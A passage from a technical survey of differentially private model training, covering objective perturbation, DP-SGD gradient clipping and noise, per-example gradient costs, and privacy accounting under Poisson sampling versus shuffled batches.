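The proof uses convexity in steps 1 and 4. Without it, the tilted loss could have several minima, and the determinant of A could be close to zero, which would leave the ratio in step 4 unbounded. Step 4 also needs a bounded second derivative, which the privacy proof for output perturbation does not require.

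### Why it usually beats output perturbation

Suppose that near its minimum J has curvature h in some direction, counting both the data and the regulariser. If output perturbation typically moves the parameters a distance r in that direction, objective perturbation moves them about rλ/h, so the loss rises about (λ/h)² times as much. At h = 0.05, five times the hospital's λ, the parameters move a fifth as far and the loss rises a twenty-fifth as much. Where the data add no curvature, h equals λ and the two methods do equally well.

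The advantage of objective perturbation over output perturbation grows as the regularisation strength λ shrinks. Reducing λ tenfold makes the noise in output perturbation ten times as large in every direction, whereas objective perturbation moves the parameters ten times as far only in directions where the data contribute almost no curvature. The trainer can therefore use a weaker regulariser, which distorts the model less.

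Chaudhuri and colleagues also compare how many records each method needs to come within α of the loss of a reference classifier of length R. Up to logarithmic factors, the requirement includes a term of order dR²/(α^(3/2)ε) for output perturbation and dR/(αε) for objective perturbation. Halving α multiplies the first term by about 2.8 and the second by 2. Both methods also need about R²/α² records for reasons unrelated to privacy, so the difference matters most when ε is small or d is large.

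Their experiments used two datasets. Adult has 45,220 people with 105 features each, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They also took 70,000 network connections with 119 features each from KDDCup99, where the task is to detect denial-of-service attacks. They trained logistic regression and a support vector machine with a smoothed loss. Each private result is an average over 50 training runs on each of ten train-test splits. The table gives test errors at ε = 0.1, with the best λ for each method.

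| Dataset and classifier | No privacy | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic | 15.3% | 24.0% | 21.6% |
| Adult, support vector machine | 15.2% | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| KDDCup99, logistic | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| KDDCup99, support vector machine | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Always predicting the more common class gives an error of about 25% on Adult, so output perturbation learned almost nothing there. In three of the four rows, objective perturbation did best with a smaller λ than output perturbation, as the curvature argument suggests. The results make both private methods look better than they are, because choosing λ by its test error uses the data without counting towards ε. Adult was too small for private tuning, but in a further test on KDDCup99 the researchers chose λ privately, at ε = 0.01 and 0.05, and objective perturbation still did better in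 every comparison.

Objective perturbation did worse than output perturbation with some poorly chosen regularisers. At λ = 10⁻⁴, its logistic classifier on Adult had an error rate of 82%, against 52% for output perturbation. Noise alone should give an error rate near 50%, since it is as likely to point one way as the other. The paper does not explain the higher figure.

### Gaussian noise and a gap in the older proofs

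In 2012, Kifer, Smith and Thakurta gave a version of objective perturbation with Gaussian noise, but their privacy proof contained an error that went unnoticed for about a decade. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (Redberg, Koskela and Wang, 2024) describes and repairs the error, which Agarwal and colleagues found independently in 2023.

With Gaussian noise, the comparison in step 2 depends on the product bᵀg, where g is the gradient of the differing record's loss at the published parameters. The 2012 proof treated g as independent of b, in which case the product's typical size would not depend on the number of parameters, d. But g depends on b through the published parameters. If g could align with b, the product could be about √d times as large, or ten times as large in the hospital example.

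The conclusion still holds for linear classifiers, because the gradient g always lies along the record's feature vector x, which the noise cannot change. The same is true of any generalised linear model, meaning one whose loss depends on θ only through xᵀθ. For other smooth convex losses, Redberg and colleagues prove a guarantee that weakens as d grows. The pure-ε proof above is unaffected, because it uses only the length of g and covers only linear classifiers.

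The repaired analysis also needs much less noise. Under the add-or-remove definition, with δ = 10⁻⁵, the 2012 theorem gives the hospital a standard deviation of 20 for each entry of b, while the new formula gives about 7.4. No analysis covering all the permitted losses could go below 7.0, because objective perturbation with a linear loss is exactly the Gaussian mechanism.

### Solvers that stop early

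As with output perturbation, the privacy proof assumes that the solver finds the exact minimiser. In 2019, Iyengar and colleagues proposed approximate minima perturbation, which removes this requirement. The solver minimises the perturbed loss until the gradient norm falls below a fixed tolerance, and the trainer then adds a second, much smaller amount of Gaussian noise to the parameters.

The privacy argument treats the result as two releases. Objective perturbation protects the exact minimiser, and the second dose of noise hides the solver's remaining error. Strong convexity bounds that error, as in the previous section. If the hospital's solver stops at a gradient length of 10⁻⁸, the errors on two neighbouring datasets differ by at most 2 × 10⁻⁶. A noise vector only about 0.002 long is enough to hide this difference with ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The original privacy proof for this method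 had the same gap as the 2012 proof, and Redberg and colleagues repair it for generalised linear models.

*Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) shows that a similar two-stage method can be fast and accurate. Its solver occasionally computes a full gradient and uses it to correct the quicker single-record gradients in between. It needs on the order of n log n gradient evaluations, compared with about n² for the noisy gradient method of 2014. For 100,000 records, ignoring constants, that is about a million gradient evaluations instead of ten billion.

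Objective perturbation provably achieves the best possible order of excess population risk, because the regulariser that the privacy proof requires also limits overfitting. If the hospital restricts the parameter vector to a length of at most 5 and sets δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the bound on this risk for exact minimisation is 0.049, and it would still be 0.045 without the privacy term.

This result takes its privacy guarantee from the 2012 theorem, so it also applies only to generalised linear models. The privacy proof requires the solver to be accurate enough in every run, but the solver reaches that accuracy only on average. Redberg and colleagues avoid this problem by stopping only when the gradient's norm is small enough, which the solver can check directly.

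### Comparison with DP-SGD on linear models

DP-SGD, which adds noise at every training step, is far more widely used, but the trainer has to tune its learning rate, and every trial run on private data adds to the privacy loss. With approximate minima perturbation, the trainer can try any number of solver settings on the same perturbed loss without weakening the privacy guarantee, because it covers any point that meets the stopping rule.

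Redberg and colleagues measured how much this matters for logistic regression. They extended the method to losses with unbounded gradients by clipping each record's gradient, which for generalised linear models is equivalent to minimising a different convex loss. They set the noise and the regulariser by a rule that did not depend on the data. DP-SGD ran for 60 passes with batches of about 256, and only its learning rate could be tuned. The table gives test accuracies at δ = 10⁻⁵ on Adult and on a synthetic dataset with few features.

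| Dataset | ε | Objective perturbation | DP-SGD, tuning counted | DP-SGD, tuning not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1 | 81.4% | 78.3% | 81.6% |
| Adult | 1 | 83.2% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Adult | 8 | 84.0% | 83.7% | 84.2% |
| Synthetic | 0.1 | 90.1% | 77.3% | 93.9% |
| Synthetic | 1 | 94.5% | 93.2% | 95.3% |
| Synthetic | 8 | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.4% |

Objective perturbation comes second in every row, so it beats DP-SGD here only when the privacy loss from tuning is counted. A trainer who already knows a good learning rate, perhaps from similar public data, would do slightly better with DP-SGD. The comparison may also understate DP-SGD's performance, because the best available method for counting the privacy loss from tuning relies on a looser way of adding up the privacy loss of DP-SGD's steps.

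### Losses with kinks

If the loss has a kink, many different noise vectors can produce the same output. For example, the median of the five salaries in the first section minimises the sum of the distances |θ − z| to the salaries z, and the slope of this sum jumps by 2 at each salary. Suppose an analyst ignores the smoothness condition, uses a negligible regulariser, and adds bθ to the loss, with b drawn from the noise distribution for ε = 0.5. The output is then exactly 38,000 when b is between −1 and 1, which happens 22% of the time. It is one of the five salaries when b is between −5 and 5, which happens 71% of the time. If someone with a different salary had replaced the person earning 38,000, the analyst would almost never have published exactly 38,000, so the true δ is at least 0.22.

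More noise does not remove the problem. In *Random Tilts to Find Stationary Points in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Areces, Duchi and Sommers (2026) use the same kind of random tilt to find parameters at which the population loss is nearly flat, even if it has kinks. For a problem of the hospital's size, their tilt would be about eight times as strong as objective perturbation needs for a smooth loss at ε = 0.5. But they point out that the privacy argument for objective perturbation fails in their setting, because the output can identify a particular record through a kink with positive probability. They suggest that their techniques might lead to stronger privacy guarantees, but do not prove any.

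Chaudhuri and colleagues deal with kinks by smoothing the loss first. For the support vector machine, they replace the kink with a parabola that extends a distance h to either side, which gives c = 1/(2h). This restores privacy, but Bassily, Smith and Thakurta prove that it cannot give the best possible accuracy for every dataset. They consider a single parameter θ between −2 and 2 and construct two datasets that pull h in opposite directions:

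- **Wide smoothing fails on the first.** A third of the records have the loss max(0, 1 + θ) and the rest have max(0, −1 − θ), so θ = −1 fits every record perfectly. Smoothing moves the minimum by h/3, because the groups are unequal. This raises the summed loss by about nh/9.
- **Narrow smoothing fails on the second.** Slightly under half the records have the loss max(0, 1 + θ) and the rest have max(0, 1 − θ), with a difference of 1/(16h) records between the groups. The best parameter is θ = 1. But a small h makes c large, and privacy then requires a regulariser strong enough to hold θ near ε/4. This raises the summed loss by about 1/(16h).

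The trainer must fix h without looking at the data, and the best compromise is proportional to 1/√n. One of the two datasets then has an excess summed loss of order √n, whereas the error of the best private methods grows only logarithmically with n. The difference is small at moderate sizes. For 100,000 records, the excess summed loss is about 26, or 0.00026 per record, which is consistent with the good results for smoothed support vector machines above. Noisy gradient descent needs no smoothing, because its privacy proof does not use second derivatives.

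## DP-SGD: clipping and adding noise to every gradient step

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) clips each record's gradient and adds noise at every training step, so it does not need a bound on how far one record can move the loss's minimum.

Williams and McSherry first studied gradient descent with noisy updates in 2010. In 2013, Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate applied the idea to SGD with small batches, using each record only once, which kept training runs short. Bassily and colleagues drew a random record at every step. Because an observer cannot tell which steps used a particular record, each step reveals less about it, and the trainer can take n² steps on n records. Their method assumes a Lipschitz loss with a known bound on the gradient. Neural networks rarely have a usable bound, so *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016)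 clips each gradient to a fixed maximum length, giving the method now called DP-SGD.

### One step of the algorithm

The trainer chooses a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ, an expected batch size B, a learning rate η and a number of steps T. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch by including each of the n records independently with probability B/n.
2. For each record i in the batch, compute the gradient gᵢ of its loss at the current parameters θ.
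3. Multiply gᵢ by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). Gradients longer than C shrink to length C, and shorter ones stay as they are.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by B to get the noisy gradient g̃.
7. Replace θ with θ − ηg̃.

Suppose C = 1, σ = 1 and B = 3, and the batch contains three records with gradients (3, 4), (0.5, 0) and (0, −2). Clipping turns them into (0.6, 0.8), (0.5, 0) and (0, −1), which add up to (1.1, −0.2). If the noise is (−0.4, 0.9), the noisy sum is (0.7, 0.7), and dividing by 3 gives (0.23, 0.23). With η = 0.1, both parameters fall by 0.023. Without clipping or noise, the average gradient would be (1.17, 0.67), so clipping made the second coordinate negative and the noise happened to make it positive again.

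Removing the first record would change the clipped sum by (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The change would be the same if that record's gradient had been (3,000, 4,000).

People who train ordinary neural networks also clip gradients to keep training stable, but they usually clip the average gradient. This doesn't give enough privacy, because one record with a huge gradient could reverse the average's direction and so move it by up to 2C. Clipping each record's gradient before averaging limits the change to C/B. With B = 1,000, that limit is 2,000 times smaller, and so is the noise needed to hide the change.

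Step 6 divides by the expected batch size because the actual size depends on whether a particular record is present. Dividing by the actual size would let one record rescale the contributions of all the others.

### Why the loss need not be convex

For any network, loss and parameters, adding or removing a record changes the clipped sum by at most C, and replacing one changes it by at most 2C. Step 5 is therefore the Gaussian mechanism with a known sensitivity. The update uses only the output of step 5, so the next iteration starts from parameters that are already private and adds to the privacy loss only through its own noisy sum. The total ε depends on σ, B/n and T, but not on the shape of the loss.

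In the earlier two-valley example with 100,001 records, the change that moved the minimum by about 2 alters the average gradient at any fixed θ by only 0.000006.

The proof also holds whether or not training converges. It covers every intermediate model, so the trainer can stop early or publish checkpoints without exceeding the ε of the full run. However, each record's gradient must depend only on that record and the current parameters. Batch normalisation breaks this condition because it rescales each example using the averages of its batch.

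### How the noise compares with the signal

The noise in the averaged gradient has length about σC√d/B, where d is the number of parameters. The average of the clipped gradients has length at most about C, and is much shorter when the records' gradients point in different directions. With σ = 1 and B = 1,000, the noise has length about C for a model with a million parameters and about 32C for one with a billion.

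Training can still succeed because the noise is spread over all d directions. Along the true gradient, its standard deviation is σC/B, or a thousandth of C in this example. The noise is independent from step to step, so over 100 steps its sum grows about tenfold, while the sum of a steady signal grows a hundredfold. Noise in the other directions moves the parameters perpendicular to the gradient, which does little harm where the loss is nearly flat.

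At a fixed σ, doubling the batch size or using a quarter as many parameters halves the noise in the averaged gradient. But larger batches and more steps use each record more often, so they need a larger σ for the same ε. Under a theorem by Abadi and colleagues, σ is proportional to (B/n)·√T/ε. The noise in each averaged gradient is then proportional to C√(dT)/(nε), regardless of the batch size. Over T steps, the accumulated noise and a steady signal both grow in proportion to T. The ratio of noise to signal is proportional to √d/(nε), which also appears in the rates for Gaussian output perturbation. Under this rule, only more data, fewer parameters or a larger ε lowers this ratio.

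The rule fails for small batches because σ cannot keep shrinking with B. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves that, for one pass over shuffled data in M steps, σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M), or 0.27 for 1,000 steps, to give a meaningful worst-case guarantee. Very small batches are therefore noisier than they would be under the rule. Abadi and colleagues found that the best batch size was roughly √n, which is 245 for the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Later work often uses much larger batches. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues, 2024) treats 25,000 out of 50,000 images per step as realistic.

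The evidence on model size is mixed. Abadi and colleagues privately compressed each digit image from 784 pixels to 60 features. This cut the network from about 795,000 parameters to 71,000, which would reduce the norm of the noise vector by a factor of about 3.3 at the same settings. Without compression, accuracy was about 2% lower. But adding parameters by widening the hidden layer did not reduce accuracy. They suggest that larger networks may tolerate noise better.

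### The bias from clipping

Unlike the added noise, the error from clipping does not average out over many steps. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives an example with two records, −3 and 3, and the loss ½(θ − z)² for a record z. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0. At θ = 2, the gradients are 5 and −1, with an average of 2. Clipping with C = 1 turns them into 1 and −1, which cancel. The clipped gradients cancel at every θ between −2 and 2, so training can stall anywhere in that interval.

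In the other example, the records are −3, −3 and 9, and the best parameter is their mean, 1. At 1, the clipped gradients are 1, 1 and −1, so training moves away from it. Training settles at −2.5, close to the median, because clipping gives all distant records gradients of the same size.

A larger batch does not remove this bias, because clipping acts on each record before averaging. Let s be the typical distance of a single record's gradient from the average gradient. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) shows that clipped SGD can stall where the true gradient still has length about min(s, s²/C), and that no better general bound is possible. If C is ten times s, the remaining gradient is at most about s/10, but if C is smaller than s, it can be as large as s. Clipping only the full gradient would do much less harm, since it shortens the gradient without changing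 its direction.

Earlier proofs that clipped SGD converges with high probability typically use a clipping threshold C that grows with the number of steps, but in DP-SGD a larger C also means more noise. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2026) proves high-probability convergence for any fixed C.

In practice, DP-SGD often works well even with a small C. Chen and colleagues explain this by symmetry. If the gradients are scattered symmetrically around their average, the average clipped gradient does not point away from the true gradient. Their proof guarantees progress only if enough records have gradients within C/4 of the average. For example, gradients of −3 and 3 are symmetric around 0, but neither is within C/4 of 0 when C is small. On two real datasets, random two-dimensional projections of the gradients became nearly symmetric early in training.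 This is fairly weak evidence, because random projections of high-dimensional data often look symmetric even when the data are not.

Chen and colleagues also propose adding extra noise before clipping. In the two-record example at θ = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 5 makes the average clipped gradient about 0.26 instead of 0, so θ moves back towards the minimum. The extra noise provides no privacy guarantee by itself and makes each step more erratic.

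Clipping can also harm some groups more than others. Records that the model fits badly tend to have long gradients, which clipping shortens the most. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) warns that a single clipping norm can suppress the updates for a minority group if its gradients have a different distribution of lengths.

### Choosing the clipping norm

A larger clipping threshold C reduces the bias from clipping but increases the noise in proportion. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training, although measuring that median on the private data would add to the privacy loss.

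If C is so small that clipping shortens every gradient, halving C halves both the signal and the noise. Halving the learning rate has the same effect, so the trainer does not need to tune both. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this to eliminate C. It replaces each gradient g with g/(‖g‖ + r), where r is a small constant, so most gradients have a length close to 1.

Unfortunately, this also stretches the tiny gradients of records that the model already fits well. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) describes DP-PSAC, which replaces ‖g‖ + r with ‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r) and stretches small gradients less. The table shows the length of a gradient after each method, with C = 1 and r = 0.01.

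| Original length | Ordinary clipping | Automatic clipping | DP-PSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Other methods adjust C during training. In quantile clipping, the trainer counts the gradients in the batch that are shorter than C and adds noise to the count. If the noisy count exceeds a target share of the batch, often half, C goes down; otherwise it goes up. Releasing the count uses some of the privacy budget. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), in a chapter based on work by Shulgin and Richtárik, proves that quantile clipping has a bias similar to the bias from a fixed C. A suitable schedule for the quantile and the step size reduces this bias.

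A fixed target also causes trouble late in training, when the model fits most records well and their gradients become small. C then shrinks to match them, so records that the model still fits badly lose even more of their influence. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lower limit on C to prevent this.

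*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts C without a separate count. If C = 1 and a gradient has length 0.6, the trainer can append extra coordinates with a combined length of up to 0.8 without exceeding C, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Each appended coordinate stands for a band of gradient lengths. For each record, the trainer fills the coordinates for bands above the gradient's length and leaves those for lower bands at zero. After summing across records and adding noise, the trainer uses these coordinates to estimate what share of the gradients is shorter than each band's limit, and sets the next C from that estimate.

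The extended vector is never longer than C, so Zou and colleagues can use the same noise as plain DP-SGD and report the same ε. In their main comparison, SlaClip had the best or second-best accuracy of the private methods in every setting, and it was less sensitive to the initial C.

Clipping can also treat directions differently. *DP-MacAdam* (2026) describes AdaClip, which subtracts a running estimate of the mean gradient and divides each coordinate by its own scale before clipping. After adding noise, the trainer reverses both operations. Coordinates that vary little have a small scale and therefore receive little noise. *GeoClip* (Gilani and Tasnim, 2025) also accounts for correlations between coordinates. It estimates them from noisy gradients that earlier steps already released, so the estimation causes no additional privacy loss.

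### Sign-based and Adam-like updates

The trainer can process the noisy gradient in any way without changing ε. DP-Adam passes it to Adam, an optimiser that divides each coordinate by a running estimate of its typical size. DP-SignSGD uses only the sign of each coordinate, so every parameter moves by exactly η.

Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, compare DP-SGD and DP-SignSGD using stochastic differential equations, which approximate the training steps by a continuous random path. When ε is small and all other settings stay fixed, halving ε roughly quadruples the excess loss at which DP-SGD levels off, but only doubles it for DP-SignSGD. Halving ε also makes DP-SignSGD take about twice as long to level off, while the speed of DP-SGD does not change.

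The difference arises because DP-SGD adds the noise to the update at full size, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the noise. In DP-SignSGD, the noise can only flip the signs of the update's coordinates. If a coordinate's true gradient is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the sign is correct about 54% of the time. Doubling the noise reduces this to 52%, which halves the average progress but doesn't change the size of the update.

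Their bounds also show when DP-SignSGD reaches a lower final loss than DP-SGD. Let X be the variance of the noisy gradient in each coordinate, from both random batches and privacy noise. Once no gradients need clipping, the final loss is proportional to X for DP-SGD and to √X for DP-SignSGD, so with the same learning rate, DP-SignSGD does better when X is above 1. This threshold is only a rough guide because X depends on the units of the loss.

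The predicted dependence on ε held for logistic regression on film reviews and Stack Overflow posts, and DP-Adam behaved like DP-SignSGD. The advantage of these two methods over DP-SGD disappeared when Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues tuned every method separately for each ε. The best learning rate for DP-SGD was proportional to ε, while the best rates for the other two hardly changed. DP-SGD did much worse at small ε in an initial search that did not include its best learning rate, and a wider search closed the gap. DP-Adam is therefore most useful when retuning for each ε is impractical.

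### The cost of per-example gradients

Ordinary SGD computes one gradient for the whole batch in a single backward pass, which works from the loss back through the layers. DP-SGD requires the length of each record's gradient, and the simplest implementation stores all of these gradients. For an image classifier with 86.6 million parameters, each stored gradient takes about 350 MB at 32-bit precision.

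Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues compared private and non-private training on a 40 GB GPU, using Opacus, a widely used library for private training. The largest batch that fitted in memory was 268 images without privacy and 35 with it. In a separate comparison with equal batch sizes, private training increased the time for the backward pass from 164 to 681 milliseconds, and the total for all measured stages from 283 to 909 milliseconds. Non-private training processed 2.6 to 3.2 times as many images per second for vision transformers, and 4 to 8 times as many for ResNets, a family of convolutional networks.

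A trainer with limited memory can still use large batches by processing each batch in pieces, summing the clipped gradients and adding the noise once at the end. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues used batches of about 25,000 images this way when fewer than 300 fitted in memory.

Ghost clipping clips each record's gradient without storing it. For one input to a linear layer, the gradient contains the product of every input value and every error signal from the next layer. Its norm is the norm of the input vector times the norm of the error vector. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the calculation uses 2,000 numbers instead of a million. After a first backward pass, the trainer multiplies each record's loss by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). A second backward pass on the sum of these losses gives exactly the sum of the clipped gradients.

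With ghost clipping, the largest batch in the same test was 257 images, nearly as many as without privacy. Efficient clipping methods roughly halved the computation needed for private training. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) proposed book-keeping, which reuses results from the first pass to avoid the second. Book-keeping was slightly faster but used more memory, which limited its largest batch to 209 images.

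Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues also wrote a version in JAX, a framework that compiles code for the GPU. Random batches vary in size, which would force JAX to recompile repeatedly, so their code always processes full pieces and discards the surplus gradients. This version was only about 1.2 times slower than ordinary SGD in PyTorch, although the comparison also reflects differences between the two frameworks.

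Ghost clipping can underestimate a gradient's length when two layers share weights. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) points out that the method adds the squared gradient lengths of separate layers. Some language models use the same weights to read and to predict words, so the gradient for those weights is the sum of two contributions. If both contributions are the same vector of length 1, their sum has length 2, but the method calculates √2. A gradient longer than C could then go unclipped, which would invalidate the stated ε.

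Long texts are also a problem for ghost clipping, which compares every pair of tokens in a record. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) instead estimate each gradient's length from a few random projections. The table uses their formulas to compare how many numbers each method stores per record for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, with 32 projections for the randomized method. Fast gradient clipping stores each record's gradient for one layer at a time.

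| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient clipping | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Ghost clipping | 2 million | 200 million |
| Randomised clipping | 32,000 | 320,000 |

Randomised clipping also stores about 131,000 numbers for the whole batch. It sometimes underestimates a gradient's length and lets through one longer than C. The privacy proof has to allow for this error, but the required noise was close to that for exact clipping. When Ullah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on long texts, randomised clipping matched the performance of exact clipping. For the largest linear layer, it saved up to 40% of the memory and half the computation.

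## How the privacy loss of many training steps is added up

Every noisy gradient in DP-SGD reveals a little about the records used to compute it, and a training run can take thousands of steps. Privacy accounting computes a total ε and δ for the whole run from the noise multiplier σ, the share of records in each batch and the number of steps. A better accountant gives a smaller provable ε for the same run, or lets the trainer add less noise for the same ε.

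### From adding up ε to tracking the privacy loss

Suppose a trainer computes the gradient over all 100,000 records at each of 10,000 steps, with σ = 200 and a total δ of 10⁻⁵. Under the add-or-remove definition, one Gaussian step satisfies

δ(ε) = Φ(1/(2σ) − σε) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − σε)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Unlike the classical formula for Gaussian noise, this one is exact and holds for every ε. The simplest accountant gives each step an equal share of δ, here 10⁻⁹, and adds up the resulting values of ε. One step has ε = 0.0238, so the total is 238, which guarantees nothing.

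The sum is so large because it includes an extremely unlucky loss for every step. An output's privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under D and D′. With Gaussian noise, this loss is normally distributed with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. In the example, the mean is 0.0000125 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so a loss of 0.0238 is almost five standard deviations above the mean. No realistic run would have a loss that high at all 10,000 steps. High and low losses partly cancel, so the total has a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of only 0.5.

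Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this cancellation in 2010 to prove the advanced composition theorem. If each of T steps is (ε₀, δ₀)-private, the whole run has

ε = ε₀·√(2T ln(1/δ′)) + T·ε₀·(e^(ε₀) − 1)

with a total δ of Tδ₀ + δ′, for any δ′ the trainer chooses. The first term grows with √T instead of T. Splitting δ evenly between Tδ₀ and δ′ gives ε = 18 for the example.

Advanced composition still reduces every step to a single pair (ε₀, δ₀) before combining the steps, which discards most of what the trainer knows about the noise. Abadi and colleagues avoided this with the moments accountant, which tracks averages of exponentials of the privacy loss. In 2017, Mironov turned the same idea into a definition, Rényi differential privacy. For any order α above 1, the Rényi loss of a step is

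R(α) = ln(average of e^((α−1) · privacy loss)) / (α − 1)

The Rényi loss of a Gaussian step at order α is α/(2σ²). Losses of the same order add up over the steps, and their total R(α) converts to ε = R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). In the example, the total is α/8, and ε is smallest at an order of about 10.6, where it equals 2.5.

Converting Rényi loss to ε gives a slightly larger ε than necessary, because no single Rényi order describes the whole distribution of the privacy loss. Newer accountants compute that distribution numerically. They divide the possible losses into narrow bins, combine the steps with a fast Fourier transform, and compute δ as the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − privacy loss)). Rounding the losses up gives an upper bound on ε and rounding them down gives a lower bound, so the trainer can see how little ε could still be improved. The example doesn't need this numerical work, since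 a sum of normal variables is itself normal. T Gaussian steps together reveal exactly as much as one step with noise multiplier σ/√T. In the example, this multiplier is 2, and the exact formula gives ε = 1.99.

| Accounting method | Total ε for the same run |
|---|---|
| Adding up ε | 238 |
| Advanced composition | 18 |
| Rényi accounting | 2.5 |
| Exact distribution | 2.0 |

### What random sampling adds

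A step reveals nothing about a record outside its batch, so choosing batches at random adds protection as long as the trainer keeps them secret. DP-SGD usually uses Poisson sampling, which includes each record in a batch independently with probability q. If a step is (ε₀, δ₀)-private for the records in its batch, sampling makes it (ε, δ)-private for the full dataset, with ε = ln(1 + q(e^(ε₀) − 1)) and δ = qδ₀. At q = 1%, an ε₀ of 1 falls to 0.017, nearly in proportion to q, but an ε₀ of 8 falls only to 3.4, so sampling helps much less when the step's own privacy guarantee is weak.

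For Gaussian noise, the effect is easiest to see from the side of an attacker who knows every other record and every other gradient. The attacker subtracts those from the noisy sum and measures what is left along the target's gradient, in units of the clipping norm C. The reading x is pure noise if the target was absent and averages up to 1 if it was present. It multiplies the attacker's odds that the target was in the dataset by

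1 − q + q·e^((2x−1)/(2σ²))

With σ = 0.5 and no sampling (q = 1), a reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the target is in the training data by 7.4. If the target has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in that batch, the factor is 1.0006, because a reading of 1 is then far more likely to be noise.

With sampling, the privacy loss is no longer normally distributed, so the total over many steps has no simple formula and the choice of accountant matters more. Abadi and colleagues considered 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Advanced composition gave ε = 9.34, and the moments accountant gave ε = 1.26.

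*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares two modern accountants on a run that makes one pass over the data in 10,000 steps, so q = 1/10,000, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Rényi accounting gives the bound ε < 3.43, and numerical accounting with the privacy-loss distribution gives ε < 1.96. Without random sampling, each record would enter exactly one batch at a known step, and the formula for a single Gaussian step would give ε = 11.0.

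### Why shuffled batches reveal more

Most training software shuffles the records, splits them into equal-sized batches and processes the batches in order, rather than using Poisson sampling. Abadi and colleagues did this for efficiency but assumed Poisson sampling in their analysis. Many later implementations did the same, as *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) notes, so their reported ε was calculated for Poisson sampling although the training used shuffling.

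Chua and colleagues show that such figures can be far too low. In the run above, shuffled batches have an ε above 10.99, practically the same as without shuffling. The reported figure of 1.96 would limit the change in an attacker's odds to a factor of about 7, but the true limit is about 60,000. With σ = 0.4 and ε = 4, a δ of 0.000012 is enough for Poisson sampling, but shuffling requires at least 0.226. Even with more noise, at σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

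The extra leakage comes from the other records. Suppose each batch holds 100 records, the target's clipped gradient is +1 and everyone else's is −1. A batch without the target's slot sums to −100. The batch with that slot has only 99 other records, so it sums to −98 if the target is present and −99 if a blank replaces it. The target's presence therefore lifts one batch two units above the rest, although its own gradient has length 1. With σ = 0.5, this is four standard deviations, about as high as the largest of 10,000 noise draws. Under Poisson sampling, the rest of the batch does not depend on whether the target is in it. An attacker who knows the other gradients then sees a lift of only two standard deviations, which hundreds of 10,000 batches would exceed by chance.

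At very large ε, Poisson figures overstate the privacy loss of shuffled training. Poisson sampling then needs a larger δ than shuffling, and even than fixed batches, because a record can enter several batches by chance. In practical settings, Poisson sampling usually needs the smaller δ. Shuffling can also be incomplete. TensorFlow's standard shuffle function picks each record at random from a buffer and refills the buffer in the original order, so if the buffer is smaller than the dataset, early records tend to stay early. Neither the Poisson analysis nor the shuffling analysis covers this case.

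### Samplers that match their accounting

Poisson sampling is the obvious remedy, but its batch sizes vary, while fast training code is designed for fixed sizes. Picking random records from a dataset too large for memory is also slow.

Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, solve both problems. Before training starts, a distributed job draws for each record the list of batches it will join, then gathers the records batch by batch. Each batch has a maximum size. The code discards surplus records at random and fills small batches with blanks of weight zero. Discarding records slightly breaks the independence that the Poisson analysis needs, so the total δ grows by at most

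T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[a batch exceeds the maximum]

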